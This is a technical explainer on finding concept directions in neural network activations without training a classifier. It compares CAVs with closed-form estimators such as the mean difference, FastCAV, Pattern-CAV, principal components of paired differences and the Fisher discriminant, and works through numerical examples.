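# Estimating Concept Directions in Neural Networks Without Training a Classifier

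## What is a concept direction, and how does a trained classifier find one?

A concept direction is a vector in the internal state of a neural network that stands for something a person can name, such as stripes in a photograph, positive sentiment in a review or the truth of a statement. Researchers usually find one by training a small linear classifier on labelled examples. They can also compute one directly, most simply by averaging the network's internal state over examples that show the concept and subtracting the average over examples that do not. The subtraction takes far less computation than training a classifier. The data and the intended use determine whether it gives the same vector, and whether that vector is the one a researcher needs.

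Researchers commonly use concept directions for probing, steering and erasure. In probing, they use a direction to read from the network's internal state whether a concept is present. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general form, in which a second classifier predicts a property such as part of speech from one layer's output. In steering, they add a direction to the internal state while the model runs, to change its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) gives two common sources for this direction, the weights of a trained probe and a difference of averages. Erasure changes the internal state so that a linear classifier can no longer read the concept from it.

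### Activations as points in a space

An image classifier is a network that receives a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as zebra. The network computes in stages called layers, each using the numbers produced by the layer before it. A layer's activation for an input is the list of numbers it produces for that input. In a convolutional network, a common design for image models, a layer's output is a block with a width, a height and a number of channels, and the standard procedure flattens this block into one long list. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels each, or 100,352 numbers per image.

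Each layer turns a photograph into a list of d numbers, which is a point in that layer's d-dimensional activation space. Photographs of a zebra, a barber's pole and a striped shirt have different points. If adding stripes to an object shifts its point in roughly the same way whatever the object is, that common shift is a direction for "striped". Only its orientation matters, and researchers usually scale it to length 1.

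This supposition is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and coauthors, which stated that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. "Linear" covers several claims here. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three: a simple linear classifier can read the concept from the activation, moving the activation along a direction can steer the output, and the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions. A network could satisfy the first claim for some concept but not the second.

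The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, while the weak version covers only some. A method for finding a concept's direction needs the hypothesis to hold only for that concept. The hypothesis seems to fail for some concepts, such as days of the week, which appear to lie on a circle. Lee and colleagues found that a large share of the papers that use the term treat the hypothesis as a working assumption that justifies linear tools, and the procedure below also relies on that assumption.

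### The standard procedure

Linear classifiers on intermediate layers were first used as a diagnostic. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached them to the layers of trained networks and observed that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2018) applied the idea to concepts that the user chooses and named the resulting vector a concept activation vector, or CAV.

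An analyst who wants the CAV for "striped" first collects a concept set, here photographs of striped things. The network doesn't need a class for stripes, and the photographs can come from outside its training data. The set can be small. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. Using the resulting vectors, they found that "arms" was more important to that class than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier visualisations, in which a network's picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

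The analyst also needs a comparison set, usually random photographs, and the choice of set changes the resulting direction. Comparing striped things with random photographs gives a direction that may include much of what all textured surfaces have in common. Comparing them with dotted and meshed things instead gives a direction for what distinguishes stripes from other textures. Kim and colleagues call this kind of direction a relative CAV and use it in many of their experiments.

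Next the analyst runs both sets through the network, whose own weights stay fixed, and records the activation of every image at one chosen layer. A linear classifier then has to tell the two groups of points apart. It gives each activation a score

s(a) = w · a + b,

where a is the activation, w is a list of d weights, b is a single number, and w · a means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Positive scores count as striped, negative ones as not striped. The points with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary, a hyperplane. For any two points on it, w · (a₁ − a₂) = 0, so w stands at right angles to every line within the boundary. It is also the direction in which a step of given length raises the score most. The CAV is w, pointing to the concept side and scaled to length 1.

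These steps do not guarantee that the vector means anything. With 60 striped and 60 random photographs, there are 120 points in a space of 100,352 dimensions, and a hyperplane can almost always separate so few points in so many dimensions, however they are labelled. A classifier will therefore fit its training examples perfectly even when the "concept" is an arbitrary set of pictures. Accuracy on images not used in training is more informative. Kim and colleagues measured it at each layer and found that simple concepts such as colours reached high accuracy throughout the network, while objects and people were classified more accurately in the higher layers.

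They also inspected the vectors by using them to sort pictures by cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u · v divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. Cosine similarity is also the natural way to measure how well two estimates of the same concept direction agree, but how to interpret a value depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 100,352 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.003 in absolute value, so even 0.3 is far larger than chance would typically produce.

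### What the classifier minimises

Many hyperplanes can separate the training examples, so the fitting rule determines which one is chosen. The two most common rules are the linear support vector machine and logistic regression. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) report in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the original implementation defaults to a linear support vector machine, and that logistic regression is the prominent option in the official code repository.

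Both are minimisation problems of the same form. Write y = +1 for a concept example and y = −1 for a comparison example, so that y · s is positive whenever the example falls on its correct side. The fit looks for the w and b that make

(average loss over the examples) + α × (squared length of w)

as small as possible, where α is a number that the user sets. The two methods differ only in the loss.

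The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · s). The loss is zero for an example on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, and it rises linearly as y · s falls below 1. The band between the surfaces s = −1 and s = +1 has width 2 divided by the length of w, so penalizing the length of w favors a wider band. Training balances this width against the loss from examples inside the band or on the wrong side of it. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, part of the user guide to a standard Python library, explains that the solution depends only on a subset of the training examples. These are the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the band or on the wrong side of that edge. Slightly moving an example that is on the correct side and well clear of the band therefore leaves w unchanged. The fitted w is a weighted sum of the support vectors' activations, with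 positive weights for concept examples and negative weights for comparison examples.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability that the example shows the concept, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its true label, which equals log(1 + e^(−y · s)). Its curve resembles the hinge loss but never reaches zero. For an example on the correct side with y · s = 3, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.05. For one on the wrong side with y · s = −1, the losses are 2 and about 1.3. Every example therefore has some influence on w, though the influence is small for examples far from the boundary on the correct side. On perfectly separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum without the penalty, because lengthening a w that separates the classes always lowers the loss further.

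Neither problem has a general formula for computing w directly from the activations, so a computer has to approach the answer in steps, which is what "training" means here. scikit-learn's *Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives the update rule behind the default CAV implementation, which handles one example at a time. With the hinge loss, the program computes the example's score and shrinks w slightly, as the penalty requires. If the example lies inside the band or on the wrong side, the program also adds a small multiple of its activation to w for a striped image, or subtracts that multiple for a random image. The size of the multiple is the learning rate. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and the program stops when further epochs no longer improve the objective or when it reaches a preset limit. scikit-learn's suggested first guess for that limit is enough epochs to process about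 a million examples, which means more than 8,000 epochs for 120 images. The program shuffles the examples between epochs, so two runs on the same data can stop at slightly different vectors. Current tools still work this way. For example, Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for an interpretability library, uses a default classifier that wraps the same routine.

### Testing whether the network uses the concept

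A direction that separates striped from random photographs shows that the layer carries information about stripes, but not whether that information affects the output. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) treats these questions separately, with classifier accuracy as evidence of whether the network encodes a concept and a sensitivity measurement as evidence of whether the network uses it in its prediction.

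That measurement is called Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. For each zebra photograph, it calculates how the network's zebra score would change if the activation moved a tiny step along the "striped" direction. This is the dot product of the CAV with the gradient, the vector that records how fast the zebra score responds to each number in the activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the dot product is positive. A score near 1 means that the concept raises the zebra score for almost all zebra photographs. A score near 0.5 indicates no consistent effect, and one near 0 usually means that the concept lowers the zebra score. TCAV uses only the sign of each dot product, so large and barely measurable effects count equally.

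Even an arbitrary set of photographs yields a CAV, and therefore a TCAV score. To avoid reading meaning into such scores, Kim and colleagues repeat the fit against many random comparison sets, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier, "dotted" at first scored high for zebras at some layers. The test rejected those vectors, and "striped" scored highest among those that passed.

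They also tested the method in a case where they could estimate the right answer independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how much it relied on the image. For cabs, the image mattered more than the caption in all four networks, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable, and the score for the image concept rose too. The experiment is small, but it supports interpreting the score as a measure of how much a network uses a concept.

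TCAV needs gradients and a class to explain. For detection alone, the common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each input's score is the dot product of its activation with the direction, and AUROC is the chance that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it. If three striped images score 3, 2 and 0.5 and three others score 1, 0 and −1, the striped image scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the direction's length or on the threshold between "present" and "absent", so it compares directions without taking the offset b into account.

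### Why avoid the training

Fitting one classifier on 120 images takes little compute, but testing three textures at nine layers of GoogLeNet, with 500 runs each, requires 13,500 classifiers. Layers have also grown. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) give the example of EVA-02, a recent image model whose last layer produces 1,049,600 numbers per image. The work of fitting by stochastic gradient descent grows as T × n × d, for T passes over n examples in d dimensions, whereas an average needs only one pass, n × d. In their experiments, an estimator built from averages ran about 46 times faster than the support vector machine. It also doesn't require the analyst to choose a learning rate, penalty strength or stopping rule.

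Such an estimator is closed-form, meaning that the computer evaluates a formula once instead of repeatedly updating weights. "Without training" refers only to skipping those updates. The network under study has already been trained, and someone must still decide which examples show the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues start from the same two sets of images as the 2018 procedure. Some methods replace the concept images with a text description, using a model that places text and pictures in a shared space, but most direct estimators need labels just as a classifier does. As Wenkmann and Garreau note, random images are nearly free while annotated concept images are costly, and replacing the classifier with a formula does not reduce that cost.

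## How can a direction be computed without training?

The simplest closed-form estimator is the mean difference, which subtracts one average activation from another. Researchers have arrived at it several times, under different names and for different reasons. They have also proposed variants that use medians or principal components, and these can give very different directions.

### The mean difference

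Let n_c be the number of examples in the concept set and n_r the number in the comparison set. With μ_c and μ_r for the average activations of the two sets, the mean difference is

m = μ_c − μ_r.

Dividing m by its length gives the concept direction.

A program can compute m with two running sums, each starting as a list of d zeros, and two counters. It passes each image through the network, adds the activation to the sum for that image's set, raises that set's counter by one and discards the activation. After the last image, it divides each sum by its count and subtracts one mean from the other. Its memory use does not grow with the number of images. For 120 images at the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, it performs n × d additions, or about 12 million. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, solving the support vector machine's problem exactly takes on the order of max(n, d) × min(n,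 d)² operations, which is 120 times as many here, ignoring constant factors. An analyst who tests many concepts against the same random photographs can also compute μ_r once and reuse it.

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per image. Two striped photographs have activations (6, 5) and (8, 3), and four random ones have (4, 1), (0, 3), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The mean activation is μ_c = (7, 4) for the striped photographs and μ_r = (1, 1) for the random ones. The difference between the means is (6, 3), or about (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. The vector (2, 1) points the same way and gives simpler scores: 17 and 19 for the striped photographs, and 9, 3, −2 and 2 for the random ones. Every striped photograph scores higher than every random one, so the AUROC is 1.

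The mean difference and the vector from a support vector machine are both weighted sums of activations. The mean difference needs no training because its weights are fixed in advance at 1/n_c for each concept example and −1/n_r for each comparison example, where n_c and n_r are the numbers of concept and comparison examples.

Subtracting one set's mean from the other's leaves only the average differences between the sets, whether or not they belong to the concept. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of concept directions in image models, lists overlaps between labels in CelebA, a collection of labelled face photographs. In CelebA's training set, 99.96% of the faces with a moustache are labelled "male", compared with 42% of all faces. A mean difference between faces with and without a moustache will therefore contain much of the difference between male and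 female faces.

A better comparison set can reduce the problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues wanted a direction for the background in a collection of bird pictures, where the background was either land or water. Random sampling gave them directions for the type of bird instead, because most landbirds in the training set appear on land. They then compared landbirds on land with landbirds on water. Trained classifiers need the same care, since they also use any difference that helps separate the sets.

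The mean difference entered work on CAVs through *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019), a Cambridge master's thesis that later papers cite as Martin and Weller, after its author and supervisor. Martin noticed that the default classifier could return surprisingly different vectors for the same photographs when only the random seed changed. He looked for a deterministic replacement that a few unusual photographs would not dominate, and chose the closest-centroid classifier, which assigns each point to the set with the nearer centre. Its weight vector is the difference between the two centres. Martin also pointed out that this classifier needs no correction for sets of unequal size, whereas a trained classifier may need class weights to stop it favouring the larger set.

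*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, still uses the plain version, and cites Martin's robustness results as the reason for choosing it over a support vector machine. It works with cut-out image regions instead of whole photographs. It averages the regions that show a concept, such as a yellow beak, and subtracts the average of regions that show other concepts.

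### FastCAV and Pattern-CAV

Schmalwasser and colleagues' FastCAV subtracts a different average. It starts from the concept mean and subtracts the global mean μ, the average over both sets together:

v = μ_c − μ, where μ = (n_c μ_c + n_r μ_r) / (n_c + n_r).

Putting everything over the common denominator gives

v = [(n_c + n_r) μ_c − n_c μ_c − n_r μ_r] / (n_c + n_r) = n_r / (n_c + n_r) × (μ_c − μ_r).

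FastCAV is therefore the mean difference multiplied by a positive number. In the example, the global mean is (3, 2), so FastCAV gives (7, 4) − (3, 2) = (4, 2), which is two thirds of the mean difference, (6, 3). The factor is 1/2 for sets of equal size and 10/11 for 50 concept images and 500 random ones. It changes only the vector's length, which Schmalwasser and colleagues then scale to 1.

Pattern-CAV looks less like an average. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed it because a classifier's weights also respond to variation that has nothing to do with the concept. A classifier predicts the label from the activation, and Pattern-CAV reverses this by predicting the activation from the label. Each example gets a label t, which is 1 for the concept set and 0 for the comparison set. Ordinary least squares then fits a straight line to each of the d numbers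 in the activation, with t as the input. The slopes of these d lines form the vector

h = Cov(a, t) / Var(t),

the covariance of activation and label divided by the variance of the label.

Because t takes only two values, each line makes two predictions, one for each set. The squared error is smallest when each prediction equals the average of its set, so the lines pass through μ_r at t = 0 and μ_c at t = 1, and their slopes are μ_c − μ_r. The formula gives the same result. With n = n_c + n_r, the variance of the label is n_c n_r / n², and the covariance is that variance times (μ_c − μ_r), so dividing the covariance by the variance leaves μ_c − μ_r. In the example, the variance is 2/9 and the covariance is (4/3, 2/3), which gives (6, 3) again.

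This equality holds for sets of any size. The labels +1 and −1, which Pahde and colleagues use in their main text, double the covariance and quadruple the variance, so they halve the length of h without changing its direction. Schnoor and colleagues skip the regression and define Pattern-CAV as the difference of the two averages. Pahde and colleagues note, however, that the regression form can incorporate prior knowledge, such as a constraint that most entries of the vector be zero. The covariance formula also accepts graded labels, such as the share of a photograph that stripes cover, which don't divide the photographs into two groups to average.

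Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed the equivalence while running their benchmark. The vectors from the mean difference, FastCAV and Pattern-CAV had cosine similarities above 0.99 in all their experiments, and they attribute the remaining differences to numerical error. Their derivation assumes that the concept and comparison sets are the same size, as they were in the experiments, but unequal sets would change only the vector's length. Schmalwasser and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theoretical analysis, and also assume normally distributed activations, to place the expected global mean halfway between the two class means. The identity above needs neither assumption. Because the three methods compute the same direction, their agreement on a dataset is not independent support for it.

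### Where the threshold goes

An estimator built from averages gives a direction but no decision boundary, unlike the classifier that Kim and colleagues train. The direction is enough to rank images or compute a TCAV score, but a yes-or-no answer for a single image also requires a threshold on that image's score along the direction.

Martin puts the threshold halfway between the two means. With w = μ_c − μ_r, the offset is

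b = −½ (‖μ_c‖² − ‖μ_r‖²),

where ‖μ‖² is the squared length of μ. The score w · a + b is then zero for exactly those points that lie equally far from both means. In the example, the midpoint is (4, 2.5), which scores 10.5 with the vector (2, 1). All six photographs fall on the correct side.

FastCAV puts the threshold at the global mean, with b = −v · μ. The direction is unchanged, but the global mean scores 8 in the example, so the random photograph at (4, 1), which scores 9, now counts as striped. The global mean lies a fraction n_c / (n_c + n_r) of the way from μ_r to μ_c. For sets of equal size this is the midpoint, and the two rules agree. With 50 concept images and 500 random ones, it is only one eleventh of the way. If the random images' scores are normally distributed and the two sets' mean scores are four standard deviations of that distribution apart, FastCAV would label about 36%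 of the random images as striped, compared with about 2% for the midpoint. FastCAV's threshold should therefore be replaced when it is used as a detector with sets of unequal size.

Pattern-CAV doesn't produce a threshold, because its regression predicts activations rather than which set an example belongs to. Pahde and colleagues don't need one, because they use AUROC to measure how well the direction separates examples. When Zaigrajew and colleagues need yes-or-no predictions, they set a threshold after estimating the direction, using Youden's J statistic. J is the share of concept examples above the threshold minus the share of comparison examples above it, and they choose the threshold with the highest J on the training examples. In the small example, any threshold between 9 and 17 gives the maximum J of 1. Unlike the midpoint, this rule adapts to sets with different amounts of spread,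 and it works with any direction, however it was estimated.

### Medians

Martin's classifier works with any definition of the centre of a set. Zaigrajew and colleagues test one alternative, the median difference. For each of the d numbers in the activation, they take the median over the concept set and subtract the median over the comparison set.

The median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. If one coordinate takes the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 42 over five striped photographs, its mean is 10 and its median is 2, so a single odd picture accounts for most of the mean. Computing the median takes more memory, because running sums no longer suffice and the program must keep every activation, or at least process the coordinates in batches. The result also depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating the activation space rotates the mean difference with it, but the coordinate-by-coordinate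 median generally does not rotate in the same way.

More seriously, the median can discard a real signal as outliers when many activations are zero, as they are in networks that replace negative values with zero. Suppose a coordinate equals 10 for 40% of striped photographs and 0 for the other striped photographs and all random ones. The difference in means is 4, but the difference in medians is 0 because fewer than half of the striped photographs activate the coordinate.

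The benchmark results fit this explanation. On ordinary CelebA activations from the image model DINOv2, the mean and median differences both averaged an AUROC of 0.83. Zaigrajew and colleagues also applied them to the output of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The mean difference stayed at 0.83, while the median difference fell to 0.78.

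### Averages of paired differences

In work on language models, the examples often come in pairs. A researcher can give a model the same text under two opposite instructions, so that little differs besides the concept. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) do this for honesty in *Representation Engineering*. They tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and follow both instructions with the same statement.

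With N pairs, a_i for the activation with the concept and b_i for the one without it, the average difference is

(1/N) Σ (a_i − b_i) = (1/N) Σ a_i − (1/N) Σ b_i = μ_c − μ_r.

Averaging the differences within pairs gives the same direction as subtracting one set's mean from the other's. Shuffling the partners would not change the result, since each activation would still enter the sum once with the same sign. Pairs help because the researcher builds them to be nearly the same in topic, wording and length, so these features mostly cancel and the average stabilizes with fewer examples.

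The mean difference entered research on steering language models independently of Martin's thesis. Zou and colleagues describe ActAdd, a 2023 method by Turner and coauthors that represents a concept by the difference between the activations of individual prompts. With a single pair of prompts, this is a mean difference with one example in each set. Rimsky used a similar approach to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

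Zou and colleagues also use single differences, which they call contrast vectors. As the model processes an input, they also run it under two opposite prompts and subtract one activation from the other. The resulting direction changes with the input, whereas an average over many pairs gives one direction for all inputs. Computing it requires extra model runs for each input.

### The first principal component of paired differences

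The main estimator in Zou and colleagues' paper uses a principal component instead of the average. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. *Linear artificial tomography* (LAT) computes this direction for differences between activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a 2025 survey, calls LAT a foundational technique.

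For a concept such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues place each text in a template with an instruction to consider the amount of truthfulness in the text. They record the model's activation at the template's last token (a word or word fragment). They then group the texts into pairs, typically 5 to 128 pairs, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and scale each difference to length 1. The first principal component of these differences is their "reading vector". By default, they form the pairs at random and use no labels at this stage.

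It is easiest to see when this works if the pairs do have labels. Let δ_i = a_i − b_i be the difference for pair i, before any rescaling. These differences have an average m, which is the mean difference, and a covariance matrix S, which records how they vary around m. If the program does not subtract their average first, the first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

(1/N) Σ (v · δ_i)² = (v · m)² + vᵀ S v.

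The term (v · m)² is largest when v points along the mean difference. The term vᵀ S v is the variance of the differences along v, so it is largest in the direction where the differences vary most from pair to pair. The principal component maximizes the sum of the two terms, which makes it a compromise between these directions.

Suppose half of the differences are (3, 1) and the other half are (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), so the concept lies along the horizontal axis. The average squared value is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the principal component is horizontal too. If the differences are instead (3, 5) and (3, −5), the average is still (3, 0), but the average squared values are 9 and 25. The principal component is then vertical, at right angles to the mean difference, and carries no information about the concept. Scaling the differences to length 1 does not help, because the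 vertical value is still larger (0.74, compared with 0.26 horizontally).

The mean shift therefore has to be large compared with the spread along any single direction. If the differences vary equally in all directions, S adds the same amount for every v, so in a large enough sample the principal component matches the mean difference however large the total spread is. One strong source of unrelated variation, such as the length of the text or the brightness of a photograph, can pull the principal component away from the mean difference, so the choice of pairs matters. Zou and colleagues report better results when the two members of a pair resemble each other in everything except the concept, which makes S small.

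A separate problem is that standard routines for principal component analysis first subtract the average of their input. Here the input consists of differences whose average is m, so this step removes the term (v · m)² and leaves only the spread. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which makes the principal component vertical. The method now fails on this case, which worked without the subtraction, and it would fail however large the shift was.

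Zou and colleagues avoid this problem in their formula for what they call functions, such as lying or seeking power. The order within each pair is known, because one prompt asks for the behaviour and the other does not. They reverse the sign of every other difference, so the four vectors (3, 1), (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, −1) become (3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The average is now zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The squares are the same as before, so the horizontal direction still has the largest sum of squares.

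Differences between random unlabeled pairs also average near zero, because the example with the concept is as likely to come first as second. Their average is therefore useless for finding the direction, but a principal component can still find it. The signal is weaker, because if half of the texts show the concept, about half of the pairs contain two texts of the same kind and give no information about the shift. This halves the contribution of the term (v · m)², while the spread stays the same. The template helps to compensate by making the concept account for more of the variation between activations. Zou and colleagues found that texts with a strong concept do not always produce a clear response on their own.

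The sign of the result is arbitrary in every version. Since (v · δ)² equals (−v · δ)², v and −v are equally good solutions, and a program may return either. With the wrong one, an AUROC of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and adding the "honesty" direction to a model's activations would push it towards dishonesty. Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the sign. In one of their truthfulness experiments, they used 25 such examples to choose both the sign and the layer. The method therefore still needs some labels, though far fewer than a mean difference. The sign of a mean difference is not ambiguous, because it always points from the comparison set to the concept set.

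Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LAT on images with labelled pairs, always subtracting a comparison example from a concept example. For real photographs, they matched the partners at random. On CelebA with DINOv2, LAT's average AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing, while the mean difference scored 0.83. Two random faces differ in pose, lighting, age and much else, and this variation may have outweighed the shift due to the concept. Subtracting the mean of the differences before the analysis would also produce a low score, so the cause can't be determined from the score alone. Someone who already has labelled pairs has little reason to prefer the principal component. When it works well, it largely reproduces the mean difference, which doesn't depend on the spread of the differences or need a separate step to fix the sign.

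## What changes when the spread of the activations is taken into account?

The mean difference depends only on the centres of the two sets. If the activations in each set scatter widely along the line between the centres, the two sets' scores overlap, and a direction tilted away from that line may separate the sets better. The Fisher discriminant, another closed-form estimator, computes such a direction by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of a matrix that describes the scatter. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, this matrix has no inverse, so the formula needs a correction.

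### The Fisher discriminant

The within-class covariance, written C here, records how activations vary around their own set's average. To compute it, subtract μ_c from every concept activation and μ_r from every comparison activation. With x₁, …, xₙ for the resulting deviations,

C = (1/n) Σ xᵢ xᵢᵀ.

C is a d × d matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. The entry in row j and column k is the average product of the j-th and k-th deviations, which is positive if the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The distance between the two centres does not affect C.

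For any direction w, the average scores of the two sets differ by w · m, where m is the mean difference, and the scores vary within the sets with variance wᵀCw. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed choosing the direction with the largest ratio

F(w) = (w · m)² / (wᵀCw),

which *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (2023) describes as a signal-to-noise ratio. To find the maximum, let u = C^(1/2) w, where C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. The denominator becomes the squared length of u, and the numerator becomes (u · C^(−1/2) m)². For a given length of u, a dot product is largest when the two vectors are parallel, so u has to point along C^(−1/2) m. Converting back gives

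w = C⁻¹ m,

and the maximum of F is mᵀC⁻¹m. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, describe the same calculation geometrically. Multiplying every activation by C^(−1/2) makes the scatter equal in all directions, and the Fisher discriminant is the mean difference of these rescaled activations.

In the six-photograph example, the variance is 2.67 horizontally and 1.33 vertically, with a covariance of −0.33. The mean difference is (6, 3), and multiplying it by C⁻¹ gives a vector along (9, 10). This new direction is about 21 degrees from the mean difference and relies less on the noisier horizontal coordinate. F rises from 21.1 to 24.4.

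### When it is the best possible direction

Suppose the activations in both sets follow Gaussian distributions with different means but the same covariance C. The logarithm of the density for a set with mean μ is −½ (a − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(a − μ) plus a constant. When one log density is subtracted from the other, the quadratic terms aᵀC⁻¹a cancel, leaving

log [p_c(a) / p_r(a)] = mᵀC⁻¹a + constant.

The Fisher score therefore ranks activations by how much more likely they are under the concept distribution than under the comparison distribution. No other score, including one from a nonlinear classifier, can then have a higher AUROC (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). If the two sets are equally common, a threshold at the midpoint between the means also gives the lowest possible error rate (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010, *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional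 Space*).

If the two covariances differ, the quadratic terms do not cancel and the best boundary is curved. The covariances may well differ when the comparison set is random photographs, which probably vary in more ways than photographs chosen for one concept. The Fisher discriminant still maximises F, but a different classifier may make fewer errors.

Correlation between coordinates can matter even when one of them carries no information about the concept on its own. Let the mean difference be (1, 0), let both coordinates have variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Then

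C = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1], and C⁻¹m is proportional to (1, −0.8),

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. The two directions are about 39 degrees apart. The first coordinate might respond to both stripes and image contrast, and the second only to contrast. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate removes much of the variation due to contrast from the first and leaves the stripes signal intact.

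For Gaussian scores with equal variance in both sets, the AUROC is Φ(g / √2), where g is the gap between the average scores in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along the mean difference, g is 1 and the AUROC is 0.76. Along the Fisher discriminant, g² is 1 / (1 − 0.8²) = 2.78, so g is 1.67 and the AUROC is 0.88. With a threshold midway between the two averages, the error rate falls from 31% to 20%. Fan and colleagues give the general factor for this two-coordinate case as 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. The factor grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, because the second coordinate then predicts the noise in the first almost perfectly.

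### When the two directions coincide

The Fisher discriminant C⁻¹m has the same direction as the mean difference m exactly when m is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix C, meaning that multiplying m by C changes only its length. If Cm = em for some number e, then C⁻¹m = m / e, which is parallel to m. Conversely, if C⁻¹m is a multiple of m, multiplying both by C shows that Cm is a multiple of m too. The eigenvalue e equals the variance along m.

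Papers on concept directions often state a stronger condition. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV matches the Fisher discriminant when the within-class covariance is isotropic, meaning that the activations vary equally in all directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a similar condition for language models. Equal spread is sufficient because it makes every vector an eigenvector, but it is not necessary. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves the exact condition.

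In the correlated example, the eigenvectors of C are (1, 1), with variance 1.8, and (1, −1), with variance 0.2. The two directions would coincide if the mean difference were either eigenvector, even though one variance is nine times the other. With a mean difference of (1, 1), the AUROC would be only 0.77, because the concept would shift activations along the direction in which they vary most. With (1, −1), it would be 0.99. Agreement between the two estimators therefore doesn't show that either separates the sets well.

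How far apart can they be? Let k be the largest eigenvalue of C divided by the smallest. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* proves that the cosine similarity is at least 1/k, so the angle is always below 90 degrees. The Kantorovich inequality, a standard result about positive definite matrices, gives the exact minimum:

cosine similarity ≥ 2√k / (1 + k).

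A two-dimensional example reaches the stated minimum. Let the variances be k and 1 along the two axes, with no correlation, and let m = (√k, 1). Then C⁻¹m = (1/√k, 1). The dot product of m and C⁻¹m is 2, and the product of their lengths is (1 + k)/√k, so the cosine of the angle between them is 2√k/(1 + k).

The minimum similarity is 1 for k = 1, 0.6 for k = 9 and about 0.2 for k = 100. The actual similarity depends on where m lies relative to the eigenvectors, and is 0.78 in the correlated example, where k = 9.

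The same inequality limits how much the Fisher discriminant can improve detection. The discriminant's gap g is at most (1 + k) / (2√k) times that of the mean difference. For k = 9 the limit is 1.67, which the correlated example reaches because its mean difference lies halfway between the two eigenvectors. The largest improvement in detection therefore doesn't occur at the largest angle.

### Too few examples to invert the covariance

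These comparisons assume that C is known, but an analyst has to estimate it from the same examples as the means. The deviations from the mean sum to zero in each set, so n examples provide at most n − 2 independent deviations. ResNet50's last convolutional layer has 100,352 dimensions, and the deviations of 120 photographs span at most 118 of them. The estimated variance is zero in the remaining 100,234, so inverting the estimate of C would mean dividing by zero. Fisher's ratio has no useful maximum either because, as Jung (2016) explains in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, F is infinite for the infinitely many directions that have a gap between the sets but no variance within them.

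Having more examples than dimensions makes C invertible but not necessarily accurate. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) notes that C has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries to estimate, between 2.4 and 4.7 million for its language models, and warns that errors in these estimates carry over to the direction. The ResNet50 layer has about 5 billion entries to estimate. Inverting C makes the problem worse because it gives the most weight to directions with the smallest estimated variance, including those where the estimate is too small by chance. *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) cites a 2004 proof by Bickel and Levina that the discriminant's error rate approaches 50%, the same as guessing, as the number of dimensions outgrows the number of examples.

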